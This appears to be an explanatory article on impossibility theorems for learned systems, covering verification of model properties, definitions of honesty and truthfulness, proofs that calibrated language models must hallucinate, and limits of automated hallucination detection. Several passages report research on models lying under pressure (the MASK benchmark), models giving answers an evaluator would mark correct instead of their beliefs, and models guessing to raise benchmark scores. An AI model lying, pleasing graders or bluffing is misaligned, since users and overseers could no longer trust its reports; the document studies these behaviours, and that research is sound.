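# Impossibility results in machine learning about knowledge, honesty and verification

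## What does an impossibility result about a learned system say?

An impossibility result in machine learning is a proof, or an argument intended as one, that no method of a stated kind can guarantee a stated property of a learned system. The property may be that the system's statements are true, that it reports what it believes, or that it will always behave as its makers require. Impossibility results are older than machine learning. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved the most famous ones in the 1930s, Gödel's about formal proof and Turing's about computer programs.

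A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from data. A programmer writes every step of a sorting routine, and a mathematician can prove from its text that it will sort any list. Nobody writes the rules of a language model such as ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Engineers choose a general formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure gradually changes them until the formula's outputs fit a very large body of text. Further training rewards the answers that graders prefer. The engineers can read every weight in the finished system, but they can't point to a line of code that makes it tell the truth.

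### The four parts

Somebody has to decide whether such a system has the required property. Call that person or procedure the verifier. Every impossibility result about learned systems then has four parts:

- the property that the verifier must establish;
- the class of systems that the verifier may face;
- the verifier's access and resources. Access may mean the output text alone, answers to queries of the verifier's choosing, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output), or the full weights or code. Resources are mostly time and computing power;
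- the standard of guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds for every system and input in the class, including the most awkward one. A weaker standard asks only for the right verdict with high probability.

The requirement to spell these things out comes from older fields. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed proofs about networks of communicating computers and asked that each one describe the problem separately from the solutions it allows. Someone who claims that no algorithm will work has to define what counts as an algorithm and as working, while an algorithm's designer can get by with a loose idea of the task.

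Lynch also found that all hundred-odd proofs rest on the idea that a computer will do the same thing in two situations that look the same to it. This applies directly to verifiers. If two systems look identical to a verifier, it gives them the same verdict, and if only one of them has the property, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

### A worked example

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A system takes in a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a hidden number t, and 0 otherwise. The system's only weight is t, which is also between 0 and 1. The system counts as acceptable if t is at most 0.05, which means it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the possible inputs.

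Suppose one system has t = 0.04, which is acceptable, and another has t = 0.06, which is not. They disagree only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A verifier who fixes a finite list of queries in advance, with none in that range, will get the same answers from both.

Agarwal's conclusion that no finite verifier can tell the two systems apart is too strong. For the query x = 0.05, the first system returns 1 and the second returns 0, and anyone who knows the pass mark would think to try that query. It is true, however, that no finite number of queries lets a verifier decide correctly, for every t between 0 and 1, whether t is at most 0.05.

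To prove this, suppose the system has t exactly equal to 0.05. The verifier makes its queries, perhaps choosing each one based on earlier answers, and stops. Suppose its smallest query above 0.05 was 0.0501. A second system with t = 0.05005 would give the same answers, because both systems output 0 on queries up to 0.05 and 1 on queries from 0.0501 upward. The verifier would therefore make the same queries and return the same verdict, even though only the first system is acceptable. (If the verifier made no query above 0.05, the second system can have any larger t.) With finer queries, the second system's t has to be closer to 0.05, but such a system still exists.

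That is a real theorem, though a tiny one, and it needs all four of its parts. If the verifier can read the weight, one comparison with 0.05 settles the matter. If the class includes only systems whose t is a whole number of hundredths, a single query at 0.055 decides every case. If the property is softened so that the verifier must approve everything up to 0.05 and reject everything from 0.07, but may give either verdict in between, one query at 0.06 is enough. If certainty is not required and t is drawn uniformly at random from the whole range, one query at 0.05 gives the right verdict with probability one, since it misjudges only the system with t exactly 0.05. Lynch observed that engineers often respond to impossibility proofs in this way, by settling for a solution that works with "sufficiently high probability".

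How reassuring this is depends on the class of systems. Thresholds are unusually easy to verify because the inputs lie on a line, so the answer at one input gives information about every input to one side of it. Prompts to a language model have no such order. Agarwal's general theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs, the class contains two systems that agree on all of them but differ in whether they are acceptable. In such a class, no query can do what x = 0.05 does for thresholds.

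A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has the property. A verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete, so the difficulty is in having both. Suppose the verifier queries the threshold system at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Every system with t below 0.1 returns nine 1s. A verifier that approves on nine 1s is unsound, because it will approve the system with t = 0.09, which lacks the property. A sound verifier using these queries therefore has to reject on nine 1s, which means rejecting every acceptable system.

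With more queries, a sound verifier can reject fewer acceptable systems. If the verifier fixes n queries before anyone sets the pass mark, some gap between neighbouring queries (or between a query and the end of the range) is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the pass mark is in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject acceptable systems across a stretch at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. The verifier does much better if it chooses each query after seeing the last answer, because it can then halve the gap every time, which brings it under a thousandth after ten queries. Agarwal then argues, with the threshold as the running example, that no verifier of neural networks can be sound, complete and fast at once.

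### Where the impossibility comes from

In the threshold problem, the verifier with queries fails because it lacks information. Even with unlimited computing power, it could not distinguish t = 0.04 from t = 0.06 without an answer from inside the gap.

Non-identifiability is the hardest kind of missing information to overcome, because two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. One more query would distinguish any given pair of threshold systems, but no amount of data of the permitted kind can distinguish a non-identifiable pair. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, trace this to processes that lose information, where different causes lead to the same effect and the cause can't be recovered from it. One of their examples is inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A chess player who loses game after game may want to win and play badly, or want to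 lose and play well, and the moves are consistent with both. Only a further assumption or a new kind of access can show which is true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, base their theorem about training for honesty on such a pair: a model that gives its own best guess, and one that gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark correct.

At other times the verifier has all the information it needs but not enough time. Suppose a network has 300 on-off inputs and must never output 1. Its weights determine whether it meets this requirement, but testing every combination of inputs would take 2^300 checks, or roughly 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The verifier therefore needs a shortcut. For common kinds of network, computer scientists have good reason to think that no shortcut works in every case,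 though this rests on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check).

Undecidability is a stricter limit than either. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, even with unlimited time and memory, gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. Turing's example was whether a given program will ever stop running. Each program either stops or doesn't, and for many programs the answer is easy to find, but no single method works for all of them. The result holds only for programs with no fixed bound on their memory. Agarwal concedes that it doesn't cover language models in actual use, which have a limited context window and limited numerical precision.

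Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the field into five mechanisms, and four of them fit this division. Induction and indistinguishability both concern missing information, intractability concerns computation, and deduction covers undecidability and related results in logic. The fifth, tradeoffs, covers conflicting demands, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems, and doesn't fit neatly under any of the three sources. Identifying a theorem's source matters because the remedies differ. Reading the weights solves the threshold problem but doesn't help a verifier faced with 2^300 inputs. Using a faster computer doesn't make it possible to distinguish a non-identifiable pair.

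### Truthfulness and honesty

The property itself needs as much care as the access, and never more than when the property is honesty. Truthfulness means saying what is true. Honesty means saying what one believes to be true, whether or not it is. Friedl and colleagues turn both into definitions exact enough to prove things about. Their agent has its own model of the world, which assigns probabilities to the ways things might be, and it observes some part of the world directly. Somebody asks it for the value of a quantity Y, and it answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if

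P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for what it observes. In words, the honest answer is the value most probable under the agent's own model, given what it observes. The actual value of Y appears nowhere in the condition.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truth with a football referee who must rule on an offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee follows them and makes an honest but false call, and nobody in that position could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, and so overrules a correct report. That call is also honest but false, this time because of the referee's mistaken belief about the linesmen. We can add the opposite case, in which the suspicious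 referee goes along with the linesmen to keep the crowd quiet and makes a true but dishonest call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, honesty and truth coincide once the agent's observations are enough to settle the answer and its model of the world is accurate enough.

The definition takes the question to be "what is your best guess?", so an agent that gives 40% to rain, 35% to fog and 25% to sunshine is honest when it answers "rain" without qualification, even though it thinks that answer is more likely wrong than right. If the question were how confident the agent is, honesty would need a different formula. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects other definitions that also require a model to know the limits of its knowledge and to admit them.

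*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. A system that never states anything is also both truthful and honest, so an impossibility theorem about either property usually has to require that the system give useful answers.

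Honesty matters most for questions about latent variables, which are facts that the party asking cannot observe directly. Neptune was a latent variable until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Before then, astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A model's beliefs are usually latent for its developers too, which makes honesty hard to measure.

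Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty in *The MASK Benchmark* by treating the answer a model gives consistently, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, as its belief. They tested 30 models on 1,500 cases, questioning each model once under pressure to lie and several times neutrally. They measured honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are no guide to current systems, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

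The method has a weak point, since its evidence of belief is more behaviour. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as honest and mistaken, whatever was going on inside it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more bluntly that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their agent has definite beliefs about the same list of variables as the people questioning it. Their theorem takes for granted, without showing, that a language model has such beliefs.

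### Theorems and arguments that lean on them

A theorem applies only to what its definitions cover, but people often want to apply it more widely. The best-known case concerns Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states, roughly, that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that the human mind is not a computer. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, describes the popular version of this idea as the claim that Gödel's results show "with mathematical certainty" that the mind can surpass any machine. The theorem is well established, but the argument also needs a premise that Gödel did not prove, that a person could always recognise the consistency of whatever formal system described their own mind. Nobody knows whether this premise is true.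 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that critics have raised numerous objections.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty impossibility claims about AI and mark which ones have a proof. They count Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, as proved. They count "unexplainability", the claim that for some decisions of an intelligent system no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible, as unproved, because the argument treats an explanation as if it were a mathematical proof and then applies the known limits of proofs to it. Yampolskiy's own earlier claim that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence is marked as proved with a qualification, because the proof works only in degenerate conditions that involve self-reference, such as those created by an order to disobey. The survey adds that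 the same proof would apply to control over human beings, and even to a person's control over themselves. The proof therefore probably relies on a notion of control so strict that failing to meet it is no cause for worry.

Informal arguments still have value, and some may well become theorems, but a strong feeling that something cannot be done is weak evidence. Lynch, who spent years on impossibility proofs, reported that her intuitions about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time. For example, she and her colleagues thought it very unlikely that n processes could take fair turns at a resource using one shared variable with fewer than n possible values, because there would be too few values for each process to record its presence. While trying to prove it impossible, they found an algorithm that needed only about n/2 values.

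## Must a language model sometimes state falsehoods?

A system that stays silent never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats true sentences from its training data. A theorem that language models must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, therefore needs an assumption that makes the model speak about things it doesn't know. Researchers have offered several such theorems, which differ mainly in this assumption.

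### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a large body of text to produce a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates. Their theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, which prevents it from avoiding hallucinations by making no claims.

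A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to text. They call a model calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information that it generates with probability z appear with average probability z in the kind of text that the training data came from.

Calibration can cause a language model to state falsehoods. Suppose a model is writing an obituary and is about to give the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training data. The best prediction assigns each date a probability of 1/365 (ignoring leap years), which accurately reflects the model's ignorance. But to generate text, the model picks one date according to those probabilities and states it without the probability, so the sentence will be false 364 times out of 365.

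How often this happens depends on how many birthdays are missing from the training data, which can be estimated from the data alone using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the data contains 10,000 birthday statements, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If one of the 10,000 is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was one of those 2,000, in which case the remaining 9,999 don't give that person's birthday. So with a collection of about this size, the next statement will concern somebody new about 20% of the time. The Good-Turing estimate is this fraction, the number of items that appear once divided by the total number of observations.

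Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The proof has two steps. A calibrated model gives statements it hasn't seen about as much total probability as they have in real text, and Good-Turing puts that at the share of facts seen once. Nearly all the plausible statements it hasn't seen are false, and nothing in the training data marks out the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods.

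The theorem assumes that the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains a falsehood. The last assumption makes the model's task easier and means that its errors can't come from mistakes in the training text. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. Sums aren't arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

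The bound's usefulness also depends on its constants. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at 99% confidence the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound drops below zero, giving no information about birthdays. The theorem is informative when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of reports about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. They also prove a version that doesn't assume unseen facts are equally common, but its error term grows with the size of the training set. *Innovation* (2026) gives the point at which that version becomes vacuous, which for birthdays is after only a few hundred documents.

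Where the bound applies, it is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that memorises every fact it sees and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. This model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts it saw only once.

Some hallucinations, such as invented citations, need an explanation other than the theorem. Published articles usually appear in many places (other papers' references, CVs, indexes), so few of them are seen only once, and there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented citations may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

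### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave a more general argument, which also repairs the bound for birthdays. They compare the task of producing true statements with the task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. A judge has to say which items are valid. Any base model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model's probability of generating it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. With V for the number of valid statements, they prove that

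(model's error rate) ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

The judge can make two kinds of error. The first is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so accepting one adds 1/(2E) to the judge's error rate. The judge accepts a statement only if the model generates it with probability above 1/E, so that falsehood adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

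Now suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, it also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. At most V/E of this is on true statements, because there are at most V of them, each with probability at most 1/E. The rest is on falsehoods, so the model's error rate is again about twice the judge's.

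For birthdays that are missing from the training data, no judge can do better than tossing a coin. Its error rate on those items is one half, and doubling it means that almost everything the model states about them is false. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. With probability at least 99%, a model trained on N examples has an error rate of at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

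where s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and 364 is the number of wrong dates. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, this gives no guarantee at all for 10,000 examples, about 8% for a million and about 18% for a hundred million. The guarantee is weak for small N because the proof leaves generous room for unlucky samples. They also describe a calibrated model that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest, and its error rate is at most 19.95% plus a small sampling term.

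This version counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. A calibrated base model still states falsehoods, because it gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text, and obituaries rarely describe a birthday as unknown.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a base model toward calibration. If δ is not zero, one could improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. Completed training should already have made this improvement, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it. This is a good reason to expect a small δ, though it doesn't prove that any particular model has one. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4, a model from 2023, show that the base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the version after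 reinforcement learning was much less so.

The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. Older "trigram" models chose each word using only the previous two. When such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", the pronoun isn't among the two words it uses, so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A better model removes this error. Kalai and colleagues found a similar improvement between two DeepSeek models. V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

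### What abstention costs

The inequality also implies that a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated. This is not an objection to such a model. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that a system that answers from a question-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala likewise say that their theorem should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

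In the birthday example, a model loses almost no correct answers by abstaining when it doesn't know. Suppose it gets 100 questions, 20 of them about people whose birthdays it has never seen. If it guesses on those 20, it will get about 80.05 right and 19.95 wrong on average. If it says "I don't know" to those 20 instead, it will get 80 right and none wrong. The model must recognise which facts it has seen, but the theorems don't show that it can't.

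Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still make things up after post-training because of how people grade them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In the example, guessing gains 0.05 of a point and produces about 20 falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way.

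Their remedy is to state a confidence level t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the guesser's score falls to about 60 while the abstainer keeps 80. The penalty rises to three points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints two) and nine at t = 0.9.

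The mathematics is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say themselves. The interesting claim is that hallucinations persist because developers optimise models for these benchmarks. This is plausible, but the theorem can't establish it because it is a claim about how companies behave. Nor is it an impossibility result, since changing the scoring rule removes the incentive to guess.

Hallucination rates for released assistants are therefore a poor test of the lower bounds. The bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training may have destroyed the calibration. A falling rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate, because the model may be getting more answers right or only abstaining more often. A high rate doesn't show that the errors were unavoidable either, because the theorems don't rule out abstaining. In May 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for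 Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it was known.

### A truth built to defeat the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much broader conclusion without using calibration. They consider an infinite list of questions and a function f that gives the one correct answer to each. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f. They prove that for every computable model, whatever its design or training data, there is a computable f with respect to which the model hallucinates.

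The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It treats each stage of the model's training as a separate program and lists these programs as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to question s₀, written f(s₀), as any string other than h₀'s reply. Likewise, f(s₁) is any string other than h₁'s reply to s₁, and so on down the list, so every program is wrong about at least one question. To make each program wrong about infinitely many questions, the proof chooses f(sᵢ) to differ from the replies of all the programs from h₀ to hᵢ. Then h₂₀, for example, is wrong about s₂₀ and every question after it.

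This theorem's definition of hallucination treats "I don't know" like any other string, so that response counts as an error unless f gives it as the correct answer. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict their conclusion to models that eventually answer something outside their training data.

A bigger problem is that the proof defines the correct answers only after the model's answers are fixed. The resulting f exists as a mathematical object, but its questions need not be about anything, and nobody has a reason to ask them. The proof shows that no single model can learn every computable function from examples. This is weaker than the conclusion Xu and colleagues draw, who argue that real models must hallucinate too because the formal world is part of the real one.

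The paper also lists natural tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time. One is to write out every n-letter string that can be made from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 30, there are more than a billion. A model will fail at this task for large enough n, but it can fail without stating a plausible falsehood, by stopping early or saying that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the negative result but argue that it has no practical importance. In their version, one fixed assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend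 to be.

These two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth, and so on. The program h₂₀ is wrong about s₂₀ and every question after it. There are infinitely many of these, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of the truth, so in the worst case the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. To be enough, the training data then has to contain nearly every question that people are likely to ask. The portion it leaves out is the missing portion that Good and Turing estimated. Kalai and Vempala take the training data from the same distribution they test against, so Suzuki and colleagues misread their theorem when they set it aside as a result about training data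 that differs from the real world. The two results are compatible. Errors on arbitrary facts become negligible when the share of unseen facts does, and for some kinds of fact that may never happen in practice. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

Retrieval, where a model looks things up before answering, changes the setting for both kinds of theorem. Xu and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, because the model then learns about f from something other than examples. However, a model with a fixed database is still a program, so the diagonal argument will produce some other f on which the combination fails. Retrieval helps because people have filled the database with the truths that matter to users, and these don't include an f constructed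 to make the model fail. Similarly, a register of births would supply most of the birthdays missing from the training data. When a search finds nothing, though, the usual grading still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues observe.

### Four demands on an ideal answer

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the difficulty in the way a model combines what it knows. He pictures the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. A perfect answer would meet four demands:

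- it reports the parts' knowledge truthfully;
- it shows no more confidence than the parts supplied, which he calls semantic information conservation;
- every part with relevant knowledge takes part;
- it is the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

His theorem is that no way of combining the parts can meet all four when a question makes the parts contest a fact they share. The obstacle disappears when there is no such contest.

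The proof relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. Suppose the households on a street have to decide whether to buy a lamp, and each reports how much the lamp is worth to it. Some payment rules make honest reporting the best choice for every household and always lead to the right decision, but no such rule makes the payments always add up to zero. Karpowicz treats the parts of the network as the households. When their account doesn't balance, he interprets the difference as confidence that no part supplied.

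A second version, about probabilities, uses Jensen's inequality. Suppose one part of the model gave a probability of 90% to the word that came next, and another gave it 10%. On the usual logarithmic scale, their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50%, which has a penalty of only 0.69. Such a gap appears whenever the parts give different probabilities to the word that occurred. A third version covers the transformer architecture, which most language models use. The gap there is always positive, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts.

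Three of the demands are reasonable, at least as ideals, but conservation is much harder to justify. If two independent witnesses are each right 80% of the time and they agree on a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand, we should be about 94% confident, which is more than either witness could justify alone. Whether the extra confidence counts as unearned depends on how confidence is accounted for, and Karpowicz says his conclusions are about the accounts he has declared. He also proves that meaningful reasoning can't obey strict conservation, and concludes that it is "the wrong lever for safety". If so, a designer can give up conservation, and the conflict between the four demands is no reason to expect falsehoods.

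Karpowicz also says that the theorem doesn't show that the output must be false, since excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. His main example supports this. A user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model knows that the talks took place but not how they ended. The model could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't know the outcome. This reply is true and uses everything the model knows. Karpowicz's only objection is that users may find it irritating.

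### Avoiding falsehoods and covering the truth

A model can always avoid errors by saying less, but abstaining has a real drawback when the model has to go beyond the facts it has seen. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 with a game called language generation in the limit. An opponent secretly chooses a "language", here any infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that the generator knows. The opponent reveals the language's strings one by one, and every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a new string and cannot pass. It wins if, from some point on, all its strings are valid.

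Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that wins for every countable list of candidates. This was surprising, because for many such lists no algorithm can work out which candidate the opponent chose. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, studies a weakness of this algorithm. Early on, the algorithm produces a wide range of strings, some of them invalid. As it sees more examples, it avoids invalid strings by producing a narrower range. The paper says that a generator has breadth if it can produce every valid string it hasn't yet seen. Kalai and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or miss valid ones.

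Suppose, for example, that the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number k, the same set without k. A generator can always name the number after the largest one it has seen. If k is missing, the generator may name it by mistake, but not after it has seen a number larger than k, so it wins the game.

If breadth is also required, the opponent can defeat any strategy. The opponent reveals numbers in order but holds back 1. The generator must eventually settle on "everything except 1", since otherwise it would fail if that were the true language. The opponent then reveals 1, holds back another number that hasn't appeared, waits for the generator to exclude it, reveals it, and repeats the process. Every number eventually appears, so the true language is the set of all whole numbers, yet the generator keeps excluding valid numbers. More computing power wouldn't help,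 because the generator lacks information about which numbers are still to come.

The loss in this example is small, because a generator that may produce any number above the largest seen so far misses only finitely many valid ones. The loss is larger for some other lists of candidates. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that may keep making errors at a limited rate, and measures breadth by the density of the valid strings they cover. For every combination of error rate and density, there is a list of candidates for which that combination is achievable and nothing stricter is. It is still unknown when a higher error rate lets a generator cover more of the valid strings. Most of this research also ignores computing time, so a trade-off that is avoidable in principle may still take too long to avoid in practice.

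## Can false statements be told from true ones by the text alone?

Even if developers can't stop a model from stating falsehoods, someone may still be able to catch them afterwards. The simplest way would be a program that reads the model's output and flags false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) found that such a program usually can't learn to do this from correct examples alone, but always can from correct examples together with labelled errors, given unlimited time.

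### Learning from correct examples

Karbasi and colleagues adapt the game of language generation in the limit. The candidate languages become candidate worlds, each a set of true statements, and the opponent reveals all the truths of its chosen world one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats. The opponent also picks a language model, represented as the set of statements it can produce. After each revealed statement, the detector may check whether the model can produce particular statements of the detector's choosing, and must then judge whether everything the model can produce is true. The detector succeeds if all its judgments are right from some point on, though it isn't told when it has reached that point.

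Suppose every statement is about the same computer program and has the form "the program is still running after n seconds", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the program stops during the sixth second, statements 1 to 5 are true and the rest are false. This is world 5. There is one such world for every n, and one more in which the program never stops and every statement is true. The worlds are nested, since every statement true in one world is also true in the later ones. The model under test can produce every statement, so it is truthful only if the program never stops.

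The opponent can defeat any detector here. It starts by revealing statement 1 over and over. The detector would see the same thing in world 1, so it must eventually return the verdict "hallucinates". The opponent then reveals statement 2 and alternates between 1 and 2 until the detector returns that verdict again, as it must in case this is world 2. The opponent continues in this way, adding a new statement each time the detector returns "hallucinates". If the detector always does so, every statement eventually appears, which means the program never stops and the model is truthful, yet the detector has wrongly returned "hallucinates" infinitely many times. If at some stage the detector never returns that verdict again, the opponent keeps repeating the statements already revealed, and the detector stays wrong because the model does hallucinate in that world.

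The problem is easy without the world in which the program never stops. The detector sets its estimate of the stopping point just after the largest number revealed so far, and that estimate is correct once the last true statement has appeared.

The underlying problem is working out which language the examples come from. E. Mark Gold posed it in 1967, partly as a model of how children learn to speak, since adults rarely tell them which sentences are wrong. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success, which is that every language in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale", a set of its own strings that no smaller language in the collection contains in full. Statement 5 is a tell-tale for world 5, because worlds 1 to 4 lack it. The world in which the program never stops has no tell-tale, because any finite set of statements has a largest number, say 900, and world 900 contains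 the whole set.

Few collections meet Angluin's condition. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, write that Gold's result rules out "essentially any interesting collection of languages". They also show that the obstacle remains when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent. Allowing several guesses sometimes removes it. In the program example, two guesses are enough, "it never stops" and "it stopped after the largest number so far", because one of them will eventually be right. But this doesn't help a detector, because the two guesses lead to opposite verdicts on the model.

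Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucination detection is possible for exactly those collections of candidate worlds in which the true world can be identified. A detector that has identified the true world can go through all possible statements in order, looking for one that the model can produce but that is false in that world. Conversely, they turn a detector into an identifier by treating each candidate world as if it were a language model. The revealed examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eliminates every candidate that contains a false one. The first candidate left on the list is the true world.

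The theorem concerns a detector that must work for every model, and it counts a model as hallucinating if even one of its possible statements is false. Judging a single given statement is trivial in this setting, because the detector can call the statement false until it appears among the revealed truths. The same method works for any model with finitely many possible statements, which includes every real model with a limit on the length of its output. The method has little practical use, because it amounts to looking statements up and the wait could be extremely long. But the impossibility comes from checking an infinite set of statements, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reader spotting a particular falsehood.

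### What labelled errors add

Detection becomes possible for every list of candidate worlds if the opponent reveals every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label on each. The detector doesn't need to work out which world it is in. It treats the model as truthful until a statement the model can produce appears with the label "false". If the program stops during the sixth second, statement 6 will eventually appear with that label, and every later verdict will be right. If the program never stops, no such label appears, and the detector is right from the start.

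Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is modest, because the theorem assumes that an expert eventually labels every statement, including every falsehood the model can produce, with no limit on how long this takes. Human raters label only a tiny fraction of what a model might write. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong.

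When a learner is given only statements meant to be true, a single false one can make the true world impossible to identify. In the program example, leave out the world in which the program never stops, and suppose statement 4 appears once while statements 1, 2 and 3 keep recurring. This could be world 4 with clean data or world 3 with one false example, and no later data can settle which. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* for a collection in which each world makes all statements true except one. They also show that a weak kind of negative information solves the problem for that collection. The learner sees pairs of one true and one false statement, without being told which is which. The world's one false statement belongs to every correct pair, so the learner can identify it even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

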